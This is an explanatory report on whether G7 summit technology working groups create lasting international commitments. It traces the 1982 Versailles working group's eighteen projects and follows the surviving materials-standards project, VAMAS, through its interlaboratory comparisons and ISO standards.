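# Do summit-level technology working groups produce durable international commitments?

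## What summit working groups are and how durability is judged

A summit working group is a group of officials and experts whom heads of government ask to prepare proposals or run joint projects between summits. Many technology working groups began at summits of the Group of Seven (G7), the yearly meeting of the leaders of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, in which the European Union also takes part. The 1982 summit at Versailles, for example, led to eighteen joint technology projects. Some of the bodies that began at summits still set standards, review their members or fund research decades later, while others stopped within a few years. Explaining this difference requires understanding that a summit has almost no means of carrying anything out on its own.

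### The G7 and the OECD

Six countries attended the first summit, held in 1975 at Rambouillet, France, after the first oil crisis. Canada joined in 1976 and the European Commission in 1977. Russia belonged to the group, then called the G8, from 1998 until the other members excluded it over its 2014 invasion of Crimea.

The G7 has no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *France's action in the G7* (2025). The country that holds the presidency hosts the summit, organises the meetings of ministers and experts, and supplies the resources. Members decide by consensus. The presidency rotates in a fixed order, listed in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada and the G7*: France, the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, Italy, Canada. France holds it in 2026 and the United States in 2027. The group matters because of its members.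 They produced about 45 percent of the world economy in 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G7 Do?*, and their leaders can each tell their own ministries to carry out what they agree.

Most of the work happens before the leaders arrive. Each leader has a sherpa, a personal adviser who negotiates the texts, and below the sherpas are ministers' meetings and working groups. The French ministry counted seven ministerial tracks and almost 60 working groups for 2026. Bassi and Garavoglia (1994), in *The Twenty G-7 Summits*, already saw a "creeping institutionalization", in which occasional meetings of a few personal representatives had become regular sessions of whole national teams. The communiqué, the agreed statement at the end of a summit, comes out of that year of work. It is not legally binding, and the leaders may not have discussed every paragraph in it.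 Bassi and Garavoglia thought that long passages on global issues often owed more to one participant's domestic politics than to real discussion.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has most of the institutional structure that the G7 lacks. It rests on a convention that governments signed in December 1960, and it has 38 member countries, according to the OECD's *Members and partners*. By its own count, it has more than 3,500 staff and more than 300 committees and similar bodies, with headquarters in Paris. A Council with one representative from each member and one from the European Union makes the decisions. Members pay assessed contributions, or dues, and add voluntary ones, and the Council sets the programme and budget for two years at a time, according to the OECD's financial statements. A project inside this structure has staff, accounts and a committee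 to report to, and it keeps them when a G7 presidency ends.

The Council can also adopt legal instruments. Article 5 of the OECD convention lets it take decisions and make recommendations, and the difference between the two comes up repeatedly in the history of summit promises. A Decision binds every member except those that abstained when the Council adopted it. A Recommendation has no legal force, but the OECD defines it as a political commitment that adhering governments are expected to do their best to carry out. It is a typical example of what lawyers call soft law, meaning agreed rules that are not legally binding.

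A Recommendation still differs in practice from a G7 communiqué because anyone can look up its status. The OECD lists its substantive instruments, more than 500 since 1961, in a public compendium that shows whether each is in force or abrogated. For past G7 communiqués, the French ministry sends readers to the University of Toronto.

The OECD's Secretary-General and its own sherpa attend the G7 leaders' summit, and presidencies invite the organisation to supply data and expertise. Under Italy's presidency in 2024, the G7 and the OECD launched a joint initiative on seed certification in Africa, which has since grown to 14 African countries, according to the OECD. Sometimes the OECD becomes the host body, supplying an initiative's secretariat, legal status and accounts. The best-known example is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. The G7 decided to create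 it in 1989, with the OECD contributing to the decision, and its secretariat is still housed at the OECD. Usually, leaders set a direction, officials work out what it means, and a standing organisation may continue the work.

### One promise, step by step

A Japanese proposal on cross-border data shows the stages a promise goes through and where governments can drop it. In January 2019 Abe Shinzo, then Japan's prime minister, proposed "data free flow with trust" at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Data would cross borders freely as long as governments safeguarded privacy, security and intellectual property.

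The G7's *Concept Paper on Establishing an Institutional Arrangement for Partnership* (2023) records what came next. In 2021, under the British presidency, the leaders endorsed a roadmap from their digital ministers that covered rules forcing data to stay in one country, cooperation among regulators, governments' access to data, and data sharing in priority sectors. In 2022, under the German presidency, the ministers followed the roadmap with a plan of five actions, one of which was to strengthen the evidence base. After three years the G7 had two plans, and in a later statement its ministers acknowledged "potential gaps" in the international machinery for carrying them out.

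Promises are easily lost when the presidency changes, because each new host sets its own priorities. Labour policy is a recent example. Canada, which held the presidency in 2025, convened the labour ministers only online, in December, after repeated calls from trade unions, according to TUAC, the unions' advisory committee at the OECD. France's seven tracks for 2026 do not include labour. A new host can also keep a subject but change its direction. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto counted 47 commitments in the 2025 leaders' statement on AI and concluded that Canada had deliberately shifted the emphasis from AI's risks, prominent at its own 2018 summit in Charlevoix, to its rewards. Only about one commitment in six mentioned a risk.

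The data proposal survived two changes of host, and in 2023 Japan held the presidency again, which probably helped, though there is no way to be sure. At Hiroshima the leaders endorsed the ministers' vision and the creation of an "Institutional Arrangement for Partnership". In their declaration, the ministers undertook to try to launch the arrangement within months, and an annex pointed to the OECD as a suitable home. *Institutional Arrangement for Partnership (IAP)*, from Japan's Digital Agency, describes a design with a secretariat at the OECD, an existing committee in which member governments already took decisions, and a working group for each project under that committee.

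But the host has to agree to take on the work, and the G7 countries cannot simply instruct the OECD to do so because they are only seven of its 38 members. In December 2023 the ministers were still welcoming "ongoing discussions" at the OECD, though they listed some first tasks, including a possible international repository of countries' rules on data transfers and a collection of examples of privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people share or analyse data without exposing personal details. The OECD did take on the work, and in April 2024 experts began to join a new OECD expert community on the subject. The community supports the organisation's Digital Policy Committee and its working party on data governance and privacy, according to Ruhr University Bochum's *OECD Expert Community*.

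Evidence is thin for the last step, from project to practice. The OECD's *Data free flow with trust* describes the expert community's task as helping to turn the concept into practical policy solutions. In December 2025 the G7 data protection authorities, which enforce privacy law in their own countries, called it a problem they could not solve alone. The Global Solutions Initiative (2026), a network of think tanks, found that putting the promise into effect remained difficult despite the new arrangement. Seven years after Davos, the promise has an institutional home and people working on it, but nobody has shown whether data now moves more easily as a result.

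Other promises are weaker from the start. The G7's *Kananaskis Common Vision for the Future of Quantum Technologies*, from June 2025, set up a joint working group and provided for voluntary joint calls for research projects. Before the 2026 summit, Kop judged in *Why Quantum Governance Needs More Than a Common Vision at Évian* that the leaders had identified the right concerns but created few mechanisms to address them.

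### The ten-year test

A durable commitment is a promise that members still act on ten years after they made it, when the leaders who made it have left office. Ten years is a convention, but there are reasons for it. The presidency rotates through all seven members in seven years, so within ten every government has had at least one chance to set the priorities and drop the commitment. An initiative at the OECD will also have lasted through about five budgets. A much shorter test would mostly measure the enthusiasm of the people who launched the commitment.

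Whether members "still act" can be checked by looking for standards in use, monitoring that takes place, and money that members pay. For standards, the register is the first place to check, but an "in force" entry does not prove that anyone uses the standard, and abrogation does not prove that it failed. For example, the OECD abrogated a Recommendation on digital security on 26 September 2022, but that alone does not show whether governments had lost interest or had agreed on something better. The date of the latest review is better evidence of monitoring than the existence of a review procedure. For money, only payments in the accounts count, not pledges.

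An initiative that members launched ten or more years ago then falls under one of four outcomes.

| Outcome | Meaning | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Members still use it, monitor it or pay for it | A current standard, a recent review or current accounts |
| Absorbed | Another body has taken over the work | A merger decision, and output under the new body's name |
| Dormant | It exists on paper and has no current output | A mandate or website with nothing recent on it |
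| Lapsed | It has ended | A closing decision, or no staff, funds or meetings |

These labels describe what happened, not how well a body or commitment worked. Governments may merge a body into a larger one because it did well or because it could not pay its staff. A lapsed commitment has not necessarily failed, since a promise of a fixed sum is complete once members have paid it. Canada, for example, says its 2010 Muskoka Initiative mobilised 7.3 billion US dollars for maternal, newborn and child health. The ten-year test suits promises to keep doing something, such as applying a standard or submitting to reviews.

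Nobody can apply the test to the AI summits yet, because the first one met at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023 and its promises reach their tenth year in late 2033. For now the only evidence is indirect, namely whether the AI initiatives have the mechanisms that kept older ones going. The candidate mechanisms are a shared way of measuring things, national agencies that do the work as part of their normal duties, peer review (members examine one another's performance against agreed rules and report the result), steady funding, and a host body. An initiative could still end with all of these, or last by luck without any, so the comparison gives only a forecast.

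### Survival, compliance and effect

People often conflate three questions when they ask whether a summit "worked": whether the body still exists, whether members did what they promised, and whether anything changed as a result. These can have different answers. The Global Partnership on AI, an international body that governments launched in 2020, grew from 15 members to 29 in four years, but Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024) found that it had produced few useful outputs. The paper attributed this to an unclear mission, an unstable budget and a structure that gave most members little say.

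Compliance is whether a member did what it promised, not whether the promise was demanding or had any effect. At the 1978 Bonn summit, leaders negotiated a package of economic measures that observers at the time called the West's best cooperation in decades. Bassi and Garavoglia report that members largely kept to it. The following year growth fell and inflation rose, mainly because of the second oil shock, and assessments of the package became less favorable. High compliance doesn't show whether the package worked, and neither does the bad year that followed, because the oil shock would have hurt the results of even a good package.

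One way to draw the wrong lesson from precedent is survivor bias, or counting only the cases that lasted. The French ministry's list of G7 achievements includes the Financial Action Task Force, the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, and no failures. That is normal for a ministry's public account, but a list of successes alone cannot show what makes initiatives last.

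To judge what makes initiatives last, one has to follow everything a summit started to its end, as the 1982 projects allow. Suppose that leaders start twenty initiatives, sixteen with a host body and four without. If four of the sixteen and one of the four survive, the survival rate is a quarter in both groups, and the host body made no visible difference. But four of the five survivors had a host body, which would look like strong evidence for host bodies to someone who examined only the survivors.

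The counterfactual problem is harder to solve. To know what a summit caused, we would have to know what would have happened if the leaders had never taken up the matter, and nobody can observe that. Five summits called for governments to conclude the Uruguay Round, a long negotiation on world trade, and they did so in 1993. Bassi and Garavoglia nonetheless thought the summits' impact was weak, because the talks were so technical and involved so many other countries.

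The OECD's guidance on responsible supply chains in clothing and footwear looks like a better example of G7 influence, since the OECD describes it as a direct response to the leaders' declaration at Schloss Elmau in June 2015. But at Elmau the leaders welcomed international efforts to set such standards, so those efforts had presumably begun before the summit. Dated evidence can reduce this uncertainty. If a project had staff and a budget before the summit and neither grew afterwards, the leaders probably added little beyond their endorsement.

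## The Versailles working group and its eighteen projects, 1982–1986

François Mitterrand, the French president, hosted the Versailles summit of June 1982 and argued there that new technology could create jobs if governments developed it together. On 5 June he gave the other leaders a report, *Technology, Employment and Growth* (1982). In the part that sets out his plans, *Proposals for a Concerted Development of the World Economy* (1982), he wrote that the two earlier industrial revolutions each began with unemployment, protectionism and inflation, and that growth returned only later, in the countries that had prepared for it. He thought governments could shorten this difficult period by acting together.

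Mitterrand wanted targets for research spending as a share of national income in 1985 and 1990, joint projects in fields from new energy sources and robotics to biotechnology and artificial intelligence, training for unemployed teenagers, an encyclopedia of all the world's cultures and a world exhibition in 1989. Two of his ideas bear directly on whether a project would last. Each project could have an implementation committee of public agencies from the participating countries, and each country would pay a minimum contribution.

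In their declaration, the G7 (1982) leaders agreed only to set up a working group of representatives of the seven governments and the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union. The group was to propose ways of exploiting new technologies, removing barriers to trade in them and training people to use them, in close consultation with international institutions, "especially the OECD". The leaders wanted its report by 31 December 1982 and would consider it at their 1983 summit in the United States. They did not take up the implementation committees, the minimum contribution or the spending targets. They did not name any projects either, so it was officials who chose the eighteen "Versailles" projects in the months after the summit.

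The Working Group on Technology, Growth and Employment first met on 20 August 1982, which left it a little over four months to report. It decided by consensus. Some members were close to their leaders. The American representative, George Keyworth, was President Reagan's science adviser (White House, 1983), and Sir Robin Nicholson, who later chaired the group, was Margaret Thatcher's chief scientific adviser. The group produced its report in January 1983, roughly on time.

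A copy of the group's report is in the Reagan Library's *WHORM Subject File Code* folder on the 1983 summit. Much of it is an essay on economic policy. The group conceded that innovation might at first destroy more jobs than it created, but held that it had raised employment over the whole of industrial history. The group thought governments should pay for basic research and for long-term, high-risk development, and leave the marketing of new products to firms. It argued that tight budgets made cooperation more sensible because countries could share costs and avoid duplicating work. But it warned that tight budgets could also have the opposite effect, by tempting research institutions to protect their own programmes at the expense of international ones.

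### How the group chose its projects

The group agreed on four criteria. A project should:

- benefit from international cooperation and involve several of the countries in the group;
- belong to the public sector or clearly be a responsibility of governments;
- be a potentially major step forward in science or technology if it succeeded;
- be of possible interest to developing countries.

These four criteria are sensible for choosing a subject, but they don't cover who would pay for the project, who would run it once the leaders had lost interest, or what it should have produced by a given date, so a project could meet all four and still have no means of continuing.

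The group left out space exploration, renewable energy, the safety of light-water reactors (the most common type of nuclear reactor) and deep-ocean drilling because it thought cooperation in these fields was already going well. It described its proposed projects as either new or involving "significant re-focussing" of existing work. Several were closer to the second kind. For example, the photosynthesis project relied on existing frameworks for cooperation, and the food technology project was to proceed largely through existing mechanisms.

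Each project had one or two lead countries, often the ones that had proposed it. A lead country called the meetings and worked out a scope that the others could accept. Lead countries do not seem to have received money from the others for this work. The arrangement let the group start many projects quickly without a secretariat, but it made each project depend on the continued interest of one or two governments.

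The working group wrote that finding projects that met every need and that all participants agreed on would have taken much more time than it had, and that its selection of projects "does not reflect the priorities of all delegations to the Working Group". Its members still agreed unanimously that the projects were a solid base for cooperation.

The group decided by consensus, but its list did not reflect its members' priorities, probably because each delegation accepted the others' favourites in return for its own. The distribution of leads fits this explanation. Of the fifteen projects whose leads the White House papers record, France led or co-led seven, the United States six, the United Kingdom four, Japan and the European Community two each, and Canada and Italy one each. West Germany led none of the fifteen.

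Accepting a project onto the list also did not mean joining it. In October 1983, nine months after the report, US officials counted six projects that the United States led or co-led and six more in which it had agreed to take part. The group's largest member had therefore not joined the other six, a third of the list.

### From Williamsburg to London

The White House released the report in March 1983 and called it an example of the serious work that summits could produce. Its summary emphasized two American concerns, lowering barriers to high-technology trade and tightening limits on the transfer of militarily useful technology to the Soviet bloc. At the May summit in Williamsburg, Virginia, the leaders' declaration noted the report and commended the cooperative projects, but dealt mostly with inflation, interest rates, trade and debt. Japan's prime minister, Nakasone Yasuhiro, also called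 at the summit for joint work on cancer, which the United States and Japan then began separately from the eighteen projects.

In a memo of 26 October 1983, US officials reviewed the projects and could report almost nothing but meetings. NASA had met the European Space Agency and the Japanese to define a programme on the physics of the Sun and the Earth. The US Department of Energy had held talks on fusion and particle accelerators. The clearest exception was the British project on public acceptance of new technologies. The UK had decided to pay for the studies itself, and the officials concluded that little was left for the other members to do. They knew of no action on biological sciences since Williamsburg.

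At an OECD committee meeting that October, delegations reported on the projects they led, and countries that did not attend the summits showed considerable interest in joining them. But the working group itself had no meeting planned until the British called one shortly before the next summit.

That summit took place in London in June 1984. The group delivered a further report, which the British government published as a parliamentary paper (1984), and the G7 (1984) welcomed "the progress made in the eighteen areas of co-operation". The leaders asked the group to continue and also to identify, by 31 December 1984, gaps in pollution research and possible industrial projects to reduce environmental damage. The group met that deadline too, as Thatcher told Parliament in a written answer (Hansard, 1985). But delivering reports on time is much easier than keeping eighteen projects going.

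### The eighteen projects

The Reagan Library's copy of the report is missing some pages, but together with the October 1983 memo it names seventeen of the eighteen projects. Most entries under "What was done" describe the projects in 1983, as seen from Washington, and entries that begin with "Plan" give only what the group proposed. "Unknown" means that the summit-era papers stop before the project's end, not that the project lapsed.

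| Project | Lead | What was done | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photovoltaic solar energy | Not known | Plan only | Unknown |
| Controlled thermonuclear fusion | US, European Community | High-level talks, which endorsed the existing cooperation and looked ahead to costlier machines | Unknown |
| Photosynthesis | Japan | US–Japanese exchanges opened to other summit members | Unknown |
| Fast breeder reactors | France, US | The two leads met; they expected a wider meeting in December 1983 | Unknown |
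| Food technology | France, UK | Plan: research on processing, safety testing and storage | Unknown |
| Aquaculture | Canada | Planning group met in July 1983 and planned annual meetings | Unknown |
| Remote sensing from space | US | Six sub-projects under the US weather and ocean agency, NOAA | Active, through the satellite committee CEOS |
| High-speed trains | Not known | Plan: exchange of data and feasibility studies | Unknown |
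| Housing and urban planning for developing countries | France | Plan: shared information, training and experiments with cheap dwellings | Unknown |
| Advanced robotics | France, Japan | Scoping meetings in 1983; workshop in Karlsruhe in 1987 | Continued after 1986 under a new name; later fate unknown |
| Impact of new technologies on mature industries | France, Italy | Meeting in October 1983 on French and Italian field studies | Unknown |
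| Biotechnology | France, UK | Plan: network of training centres, common safety guidelines, research on drugs for neglected diseases | Unknown |
| Advanced materials and standards | UK, US | Planning groups in 1983; a separate memorandum in 1986 | Active, as VAMAS |
| Public acceptance of new technologies | UK | The UK funded the studies itself | Unknown |
| Biological sciences | France, European Community | No action known to US officials by October 1983 | Unknown |
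| High-energy physics | US | High-level talks, which put accelerator and detector technology first | Unknown |
| Solar system exploration | US | Meeting in September 1983 to define a joint programme | Unknown |
| Eighteenth project | Not known | Not known | Unknown |

Two of the projects are still active in some form, one outlived the summit process for at least a time, and the endings of the other fifteen have yet to be traced. With so many gaps, the table can give only a minimum, not a survival rate.

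By October, according to the 1983 memo, the materials project had planning groups, agreed areas of research and an official contact point in each participating country. The officials mentioned contact points for none of the other eleven projects in the memo. The robotics project also had them when it resurfaced in 1987. Two cases are weak evidence that contact points help a project last, and a project may appoint them because its members are already keen. But they did make the project part of someone's job in each government.

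### Robotics, breeder reactors and high-speed trains

Apart from the two projects that clearly survived, robotics is the best documented. Governments were to cooperate on robots that could replace people in dangerous workplaces, a field that makers of factory robots had less reason to enter. By 1987 the work had covered space, underwater structures, nuclear plants, mining, firefighting and several other settings. The members ran their own research, and Martin (1987), in *First Workshop on Manipulators, Sensors and Steps Towards Mobility*, described the cooperation as information exchange, workshops, study missions and the preparation of joint site studies.

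The participants decided to continue "beyond the initial impetus" of the summit and renamed the project the International Advanced Robotics Programme. By then ten countries and the European Community were taking part, and three of the countries, Austria, the Netherlands and Norway, were outside the G7. Ninety scientists from eight countries attended the workshop in Karlsruhe, West Germany, from 11 to 13 May 1987, a year after the leaders last commented on the eighteen projects. The workshop programme lists 32 papers.

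The working group had France and Japan leading robotics in 1983, but West Germany and the United Kingdom kept the work going. Four years later those two countries organised the workshop and supplied all six members of its programme committee. Of the 32 papers, 14 were German, seven British, five American, five Japanese and one Canadian, and none was French.

The host, the Nuclear Research Center Karlsruhe, had worked for more than two decades on reactor safety, reprocessing and nuclear emergencies, all of which require machines that can handle radioactive material. After the 1986 Chernobyl accident, the Soviet Union bought several vehicles of a type developed at Karlsruhe to use at the site. The laboratory would have studied robots even without a summit, but the summit project let it compare its work with that of foreign colleagues. The organisers planned a second workshop in the UK for the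 autumn of 1988. It is unclear when the programme stopped or whether it ended formally.

The breeder project had more powerful backers but fewer lasting results. A fast breeder reactor produces more nuclear fuel than it uses, which is why the working group called its energy source "essentially inexhaustible". France and the United States led the project. The group admitted that breeders could not yet compete on cost with coal or ordinary reactors, but hoped that research would make them attractive within a few decades. By October 1983 the two countries had met to discuss the project's scope and expected to bring in other interested countries that December. The leaders' declarations of 1984, 1985 and 1986 do not mention breeders.

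None of the seven countries runs a commercial breeder power station today, so breeders did not become economic as hoped. That is probably the main reason little came of the project, since joint research on a reactor type depends on national programmes to build it. The lack of commercial breeders doesn't show when the officials stopped meeting.

The group proposed exchanging scientific, technical and economic data on high-speed trains and studying the feasibility of networks in Western Europe and, if appropriate, North America and Japan. The studies might serve as a basis for investment decisions. Such a project ends naturally when the studies are finished, because national governments and railways then decide whether to build. Western Europe has since built many high-speed lines, but France was already running such trains before the Versailles summit, and the leaders' declarations never mention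 the project. It is also unknown when the project ended.

### The handover of 1986

The leaders began to wind the group up in 1985. At Bonn that May, the G7 (1985) welcomed its report on the eighteen areas and asked the group to complete its review by the end of the year. They also wanted the group's environmental experts to consult international bodies about common methods of measuring pollution.

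The clearest evidence of what the leaders intended for the projects is a report in the bulletin of the Materials Research Society (MRS, 1986), a scientific society based in the United States, that the heads of state would formally give up responsibility for all eighteen at their next summit, in Tokyo. The Tokyo declaration of May 1986 contains no such explicit statement. The G7 (1986) took note, "with appreciation", of the working group's final report, in a paragraph that also covered the American space programme, the European Space Agency and a symposium on neuroscience and ethics. The leaders did not say who would look after the projects from then on. They explicitly continued only one part of the group's work, the environmental measurement task, on which they asked the experts to report as soon as possible.

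While a yearly report to heads of government covered the projects, a ministry that neglected one risked having those leaders notice its absence. After the report ended, each project needed its own reason for governments to attend and its own funding.

The materials project prepared early for the leaders' withdrawal. The participating governments and the European Community drew up a memorandum of understanding on who would take part and on what terms, and the United States and France signed it in Washington on 30 January 1986. It would take effect once Canada, West Germany, Italy, Japan, the UK and the European Community had also signed, which MRS expected by May, the month of the Tokyo summit. MRS said the memorandum would allow the project to continue after the leaders withdrew and make it easier for European countries to secure funding for their part. Presumably a research ministry could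 more easily budget for an agreement it had signed than for a line in the leaders' communiqué.

The robotics project kept going with less. Its participants decided to continue, chose a new name and found institutes willing to host the next workshop. That was enough to hold meetings, though perhaps not to pay for much else.

Other projects may have needed nothing new. The officials who met on fusion in 1983 had already concluded that the existing arrangements for cooperation worked and should continue, and the working group had built its proposal around machines in the United States, Europe and Japan that governments had paid for before the summit. Losing the leaders' attention would have done this work little harm. Projects like aquaculture and the study of mature industries were most at risk because they depended on a lead country continuing to invite people. After the Tokyo summit, a lead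 country could stop inviting them without having to explain itself to the other leaders.

### Is only one of the eighteen still active?

Nishijima (2026), in *50th VAMAS Steering Committee Meeting*, states that the materials project, VAMAS, is the only one of the eighteen still active. Nishijima works on superconductors at Japan's National Institute for Materials Science and represents Japan on the project's steering committee, so is a reliable source on whether VAMAS is active, but cites no evidence that the other seventeen have ended. Nishijima also writes that the leaders agreed on the eighteen projects at Versailles, when they had only commissioned a report. The claim about the other seventeen looks like a story that people in the project pass on, and it may never have been checked.

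The main counterexample is remote sensing, the observation of the Earth from satellites. The Committee on Earth Observation Satellites (CEOS), through which space agencies still coordinate their missions, came out of the same working group. If remote sensing was one of the eighteen projects, the claim is wrong or at least needs qualifying.

Remote sensing was one of the eighteen projects. In March 1983 the White House listed it among the five that the United States had proposed and would lead, and in October US officials also included it among the eighteen. The working group put "conquest of space" on a separate list of fields where cooperation was already under way, but that phrase covered space exploration in general.

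Nishijima's count of one may be right if "active" means that the original project still exists as such. VAMAS has kept its original name and purpose, whereas remote sensing split into six sub-projects within months and continues through a committee with a different name. This definition of "active" is too strict for judging durability, which depends on whether members still do what they promised, and on satellites they do. At least two of the eighteen projects have therefore passed the ten-year test.

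The true number could be higher. It would be three if the robotics programme was still running in the late 1990s. Fusion research and particle physics are harder to classify. Governments still cooperate on both, but they already did before 1982, and the working group cited CERN, Europe's physics laboratory, as an example of successful cooperation. Counting these fields as survivors would credit the summit with work that began without it.

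## Standards from shared measurement: the Versailles materials project

The Versailles Project on Advanced Materials and Standards (VAMAS) is the clearest survivor of the eighteen projects of 1982. Its members do pre-standards research, checking whether a test method gives reliable results before a standards body adopts it. Laboratories in several countries measure the same material by the same method and compare their results. VAMAS doesn't issue standards and can't make anyone use them.

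### Why new materials need new tests

A buyer and a seller in different countries may test the same ceramic part and get different strengths. Unless they know how much the test itself varies, they can't tell whether the part is bad. Engineers had worked out most such problems for steel and other old materials long before 1982. Traditional tests often don't suit newer materials, so Early and Rook (1996), in *Versailles project on advanced materials and standards (VAMAS)*, considered pre-standards research necessary.

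The project's first subjects included ceramics and welds, both of which were hard to standardise. Ceramics are brittle, so the organisers wanted standards written for them rather than adapted from those for metals, MRS reported in 1986. No reliable test existed for a welded joint as a whole. Bruce Steiner, of the US National Bureau of Standards, told MRS that international cooperation on such data and tests had never existed, and that people in the field had not realised how much they needed it.

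A standard published too early can leave laboratories with results that are not comparable. In *Toxic or not toxic?*, researchers invited 250 laboratories that offered a common safety test under the same ISO standard to run it on identical samples. The test measures whether a medical device kills cells. Fifty-two laboratories returned results, and the researchers concluded that the standard was not explicit enough to make them comparable. The study was not a VAMAS project, but it looked for the kind of fault that pre-standards research is meant to catch before a standard is published.

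### From a proposal to a standard

A VAMAS project usually starts when a laboratory has a measurement problem and suspects that others share it. The proposal goes to the steering committee, which has up to three representatives from each member and meets every year. If the subject is new, the committee can open a technical working area and appoint its chair. Each area may contain several projects, and according to NIMS's *About VAMAS*, the chairs and project leaders manage the research.

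The organisers then need samples that are as similar as possible, so that differences in the results reflect the laboratories and not the samples. Such samples can be expensive. According to MRS, the group on polymer blends planned to obtain three tons of two plastics and mix them into five blends. For the wear tests, the French offered to make the costly ceramics and give them to every participating laboratory. At least four laboratories in each country planned to take part, and ten or twelve companies joined in the United States.

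In a round robin, or interlaboratory comparison, each laboratory measures its samples under written instructions and sends in the results. If the results differ too much, the organisers look for the cause, which might be sample preparation, instrument settings or data analysis. They can then tighten the instructions and repeat the comparison.

The last step is to hand the method over, mainly to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies, and the International Electrotechnical Commission, its counterpart for electrical technology. Both signed agreements with VAMAS under which they would publish its work as "Technology Trends Assessments", which are quicker to produce than full standards. The British Measurement and Testing Association's *Versailles Project on Advanced Materials and Standards (VAMAS)* lists five ISO assessments, dated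 1994 to 2007. The first was a classification system for technical ceramics, which ISO's ceramics committee later adopted. Britain's National Physical Laboratory also coordinated a European project to test the system, according to CORDIS's *Testing and demonstrating the VAMAS classification scheme for advanced technical ceramics*.

### What a comparison measures

The statistics of these comparisons are fairly simple, and they explain why one country can't do the work alone. In the model behind ISO 5725, the ISO series on the precision of measurement methods, each result is the sum of three parts:

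result = m + L + E

Here m is the general average, L is the laboratory's own deviation from it, and E is the random error of a single measurement. L stays the same each time a given laboratory repeats the test, while E changes. If L and E are independent, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up:

**reproducibility variance = within-laboratory variance + between-laboratory variance**

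or R² = W² + B², where W, B and R are the standard deviations. W describes how much results vary when the same operator repeats a test with the same equipment within a short time. R describes how much they vary across different laboratories, operators and equipment.

Suppose a test of a material's strength has a standard deviation of 2 units within laboratories and 5 between them. The overall standard deviation is the square root of 4 + 25, or about 5.4. The laboratories could try to reduce it in two ways.

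| Invented example | Within laboratories (W) | Between laboratories (B) | Overall (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 2 | 5 | 5.4 |
| Each laboratory halves its random error | 1 | 5 | 5.1 |
| All laboratories adopt a common protocol | 2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Halving the random error barely reduces the total variation, because most of it comes from differences between laboratories. A common protocol that cuts those differences to 1.5 units more than halves the total. If the errors follow a normal distribution, single results from two laboratories would differ by more than about 15 units one time in twenty without the protocol, and by more than about 7 units with it. This could determine whether a disagreement between a buyer's and a seller's measurements is meaningful.

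Researchers can't observe B directly, because each laboratory's average still contains some random error. If every laboratory repeats the test n times, the expected variance of the laboratories' averages is B² + W²/n. To estimate B², the organisers calculate the variance of the averages and subtract W²/n. With five repeats in the original example, the expected variance is 25.8, and subtracting 0.8 leaves a B² of 25.

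With few laboratories, however, this estimate is very uncertain. Takeshita, Morita and Suzuki (2026), in *Bootstrap-based estimation and inference for measurement precision under ISO 5725*, give its standard error for k laboratories as

√{ (2/n²) × [ (nB² + W²)²/(k + 1) + W⁴/(k(n − 1) + 2) ] }

In the invented example, five laboratories with five repeats each would estimate the between-laboratory variance as 25, with a standard error of about 15. Fifty repeats each would reduce the standard error only to about 14, while thirty-five laboratories with five repeats each would reduce it to about 6. Adding laboratories therefore improves the estimate much more than adding repeats, but most countries have only a few laboratories that can run a specialised test.

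The method can also identify laboratories with inconsistent results. *How reproducible are methods to measure the dynamic viscoelastic properties* (2018), a comparison of tests on porous elastic materials, did this using statistics from ISO 5725. But a small R shows only that laboratories agree, and they could all share the same error. Ruling this out requires tying the measurements to a trusted reference. The same limits apply to any test that several bodies run together, including joint tests of AI models.

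### One case: calibrating an instrument with plastic

A recent project on X-ray photoelectron spectroscopy (XPS) shows how shared measurement can lead to a standard. An XPS instrument directs X-rays at a surface and counts the electrons emitted at each energy. Each element emits electrons at characteristic energies, so the sizes of the peaks in the count indicate how much of each element is near the surface. But instruments detect electrons of some energies better than others, and this bias varies between instruments, so two laboratories could report different compositions for the same surface.

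NPL holds reference spectra for gold, silver and copper, which laboratories can use to correct the bias. VAMAS project A27, in the working area on surface chemical analysis, tested a cheaper alternative, low-density polyethylene, a plastic common in packaging. According to the study's acknowledgements, two people helped to start the project, including the working area's chair, Ian Gilmore of NPL.

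Reed, Cant, Spencer and 48 co-authors (2020) reported the results in *Versailles Project on Advanced Materials and Standards interlaboratory study on intensity calibration*. They used the participants' measurements to build improved reference spectra for the plastic, correcting for each instrument's geometry. From these they calculated how each instrument responded to electrons of different energies. They then compared this calibration with the one based on gold and found an offset of about 3 percent and a systematic deviation of about ±6.5 percent on average. The agreement was imperfect but good enough to take further.

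The method then went to an ISO subcommittee on electron spectroscopies, whose secretariat is at the British Standards Institution. ISO dated its draft July 2023 and published the standard, ISO 5861, *Surface chemical analysis* (2024), in June 2024. The standard sets out how to prepare the plastic, measure it and calculate the correction, and it ties the result to NPL's spectra for the three metals. Reed, Roussel and colleagues (2025) report in *Ensuring the Global Comparability of XPS Data Through Intensity Scale Calibration* that the method agrees with NPL's own to within 5 percent. The standard came out about four years after the published comparison.

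It is harder to say how much of this the summit project caused. NPL had the reference spectra and the expertise, and could have proposed a standard by itself. But the standard was justified by evidence that laboratories' instruments differed, and NPL could not have supplied the other laboratories' instruments. The ISO document's introduction mentions "international interlaboratory studies" without naming VAMAS, and its foreword credits only the ISO committee. A count of VAMAS's standards based on such texts will probably miss some.

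VAMAS had taken up the subject decades earlier. In 1986, MRS reported that France planned reference methods for calibrating electron spectrometers, the family of instruments that includes XPS. The same working area produced the 2020 study. Few of the people who planned the work in 1986 can still have been involved by then, but laboratories still had a place to bring the subject.

### The memorandum of 1986

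The European Commission's *Signature on behalf of the European Communities of the memorandum of understanding* (1984) contains a full draft, from November 1984, of the memorandum that the first two governments signed in January 1986. By November 1984, six of the parties had named the ministers who were to sign before the end of that year. It is unclear why the signatures took more than a year longer.

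When the members drafted the memorandum in November 1984, the leaders had not yet asked their working group to finish its review, which they did the following May. The memorandum at first served to settle who would do what, who would pay and who could use the results. MRS emphasised in 1986 that it would also let the project survive the leaders' withdrawal, but given the timing, this was probably more a benefit that members came to appreciate than their original reason for drafting it.

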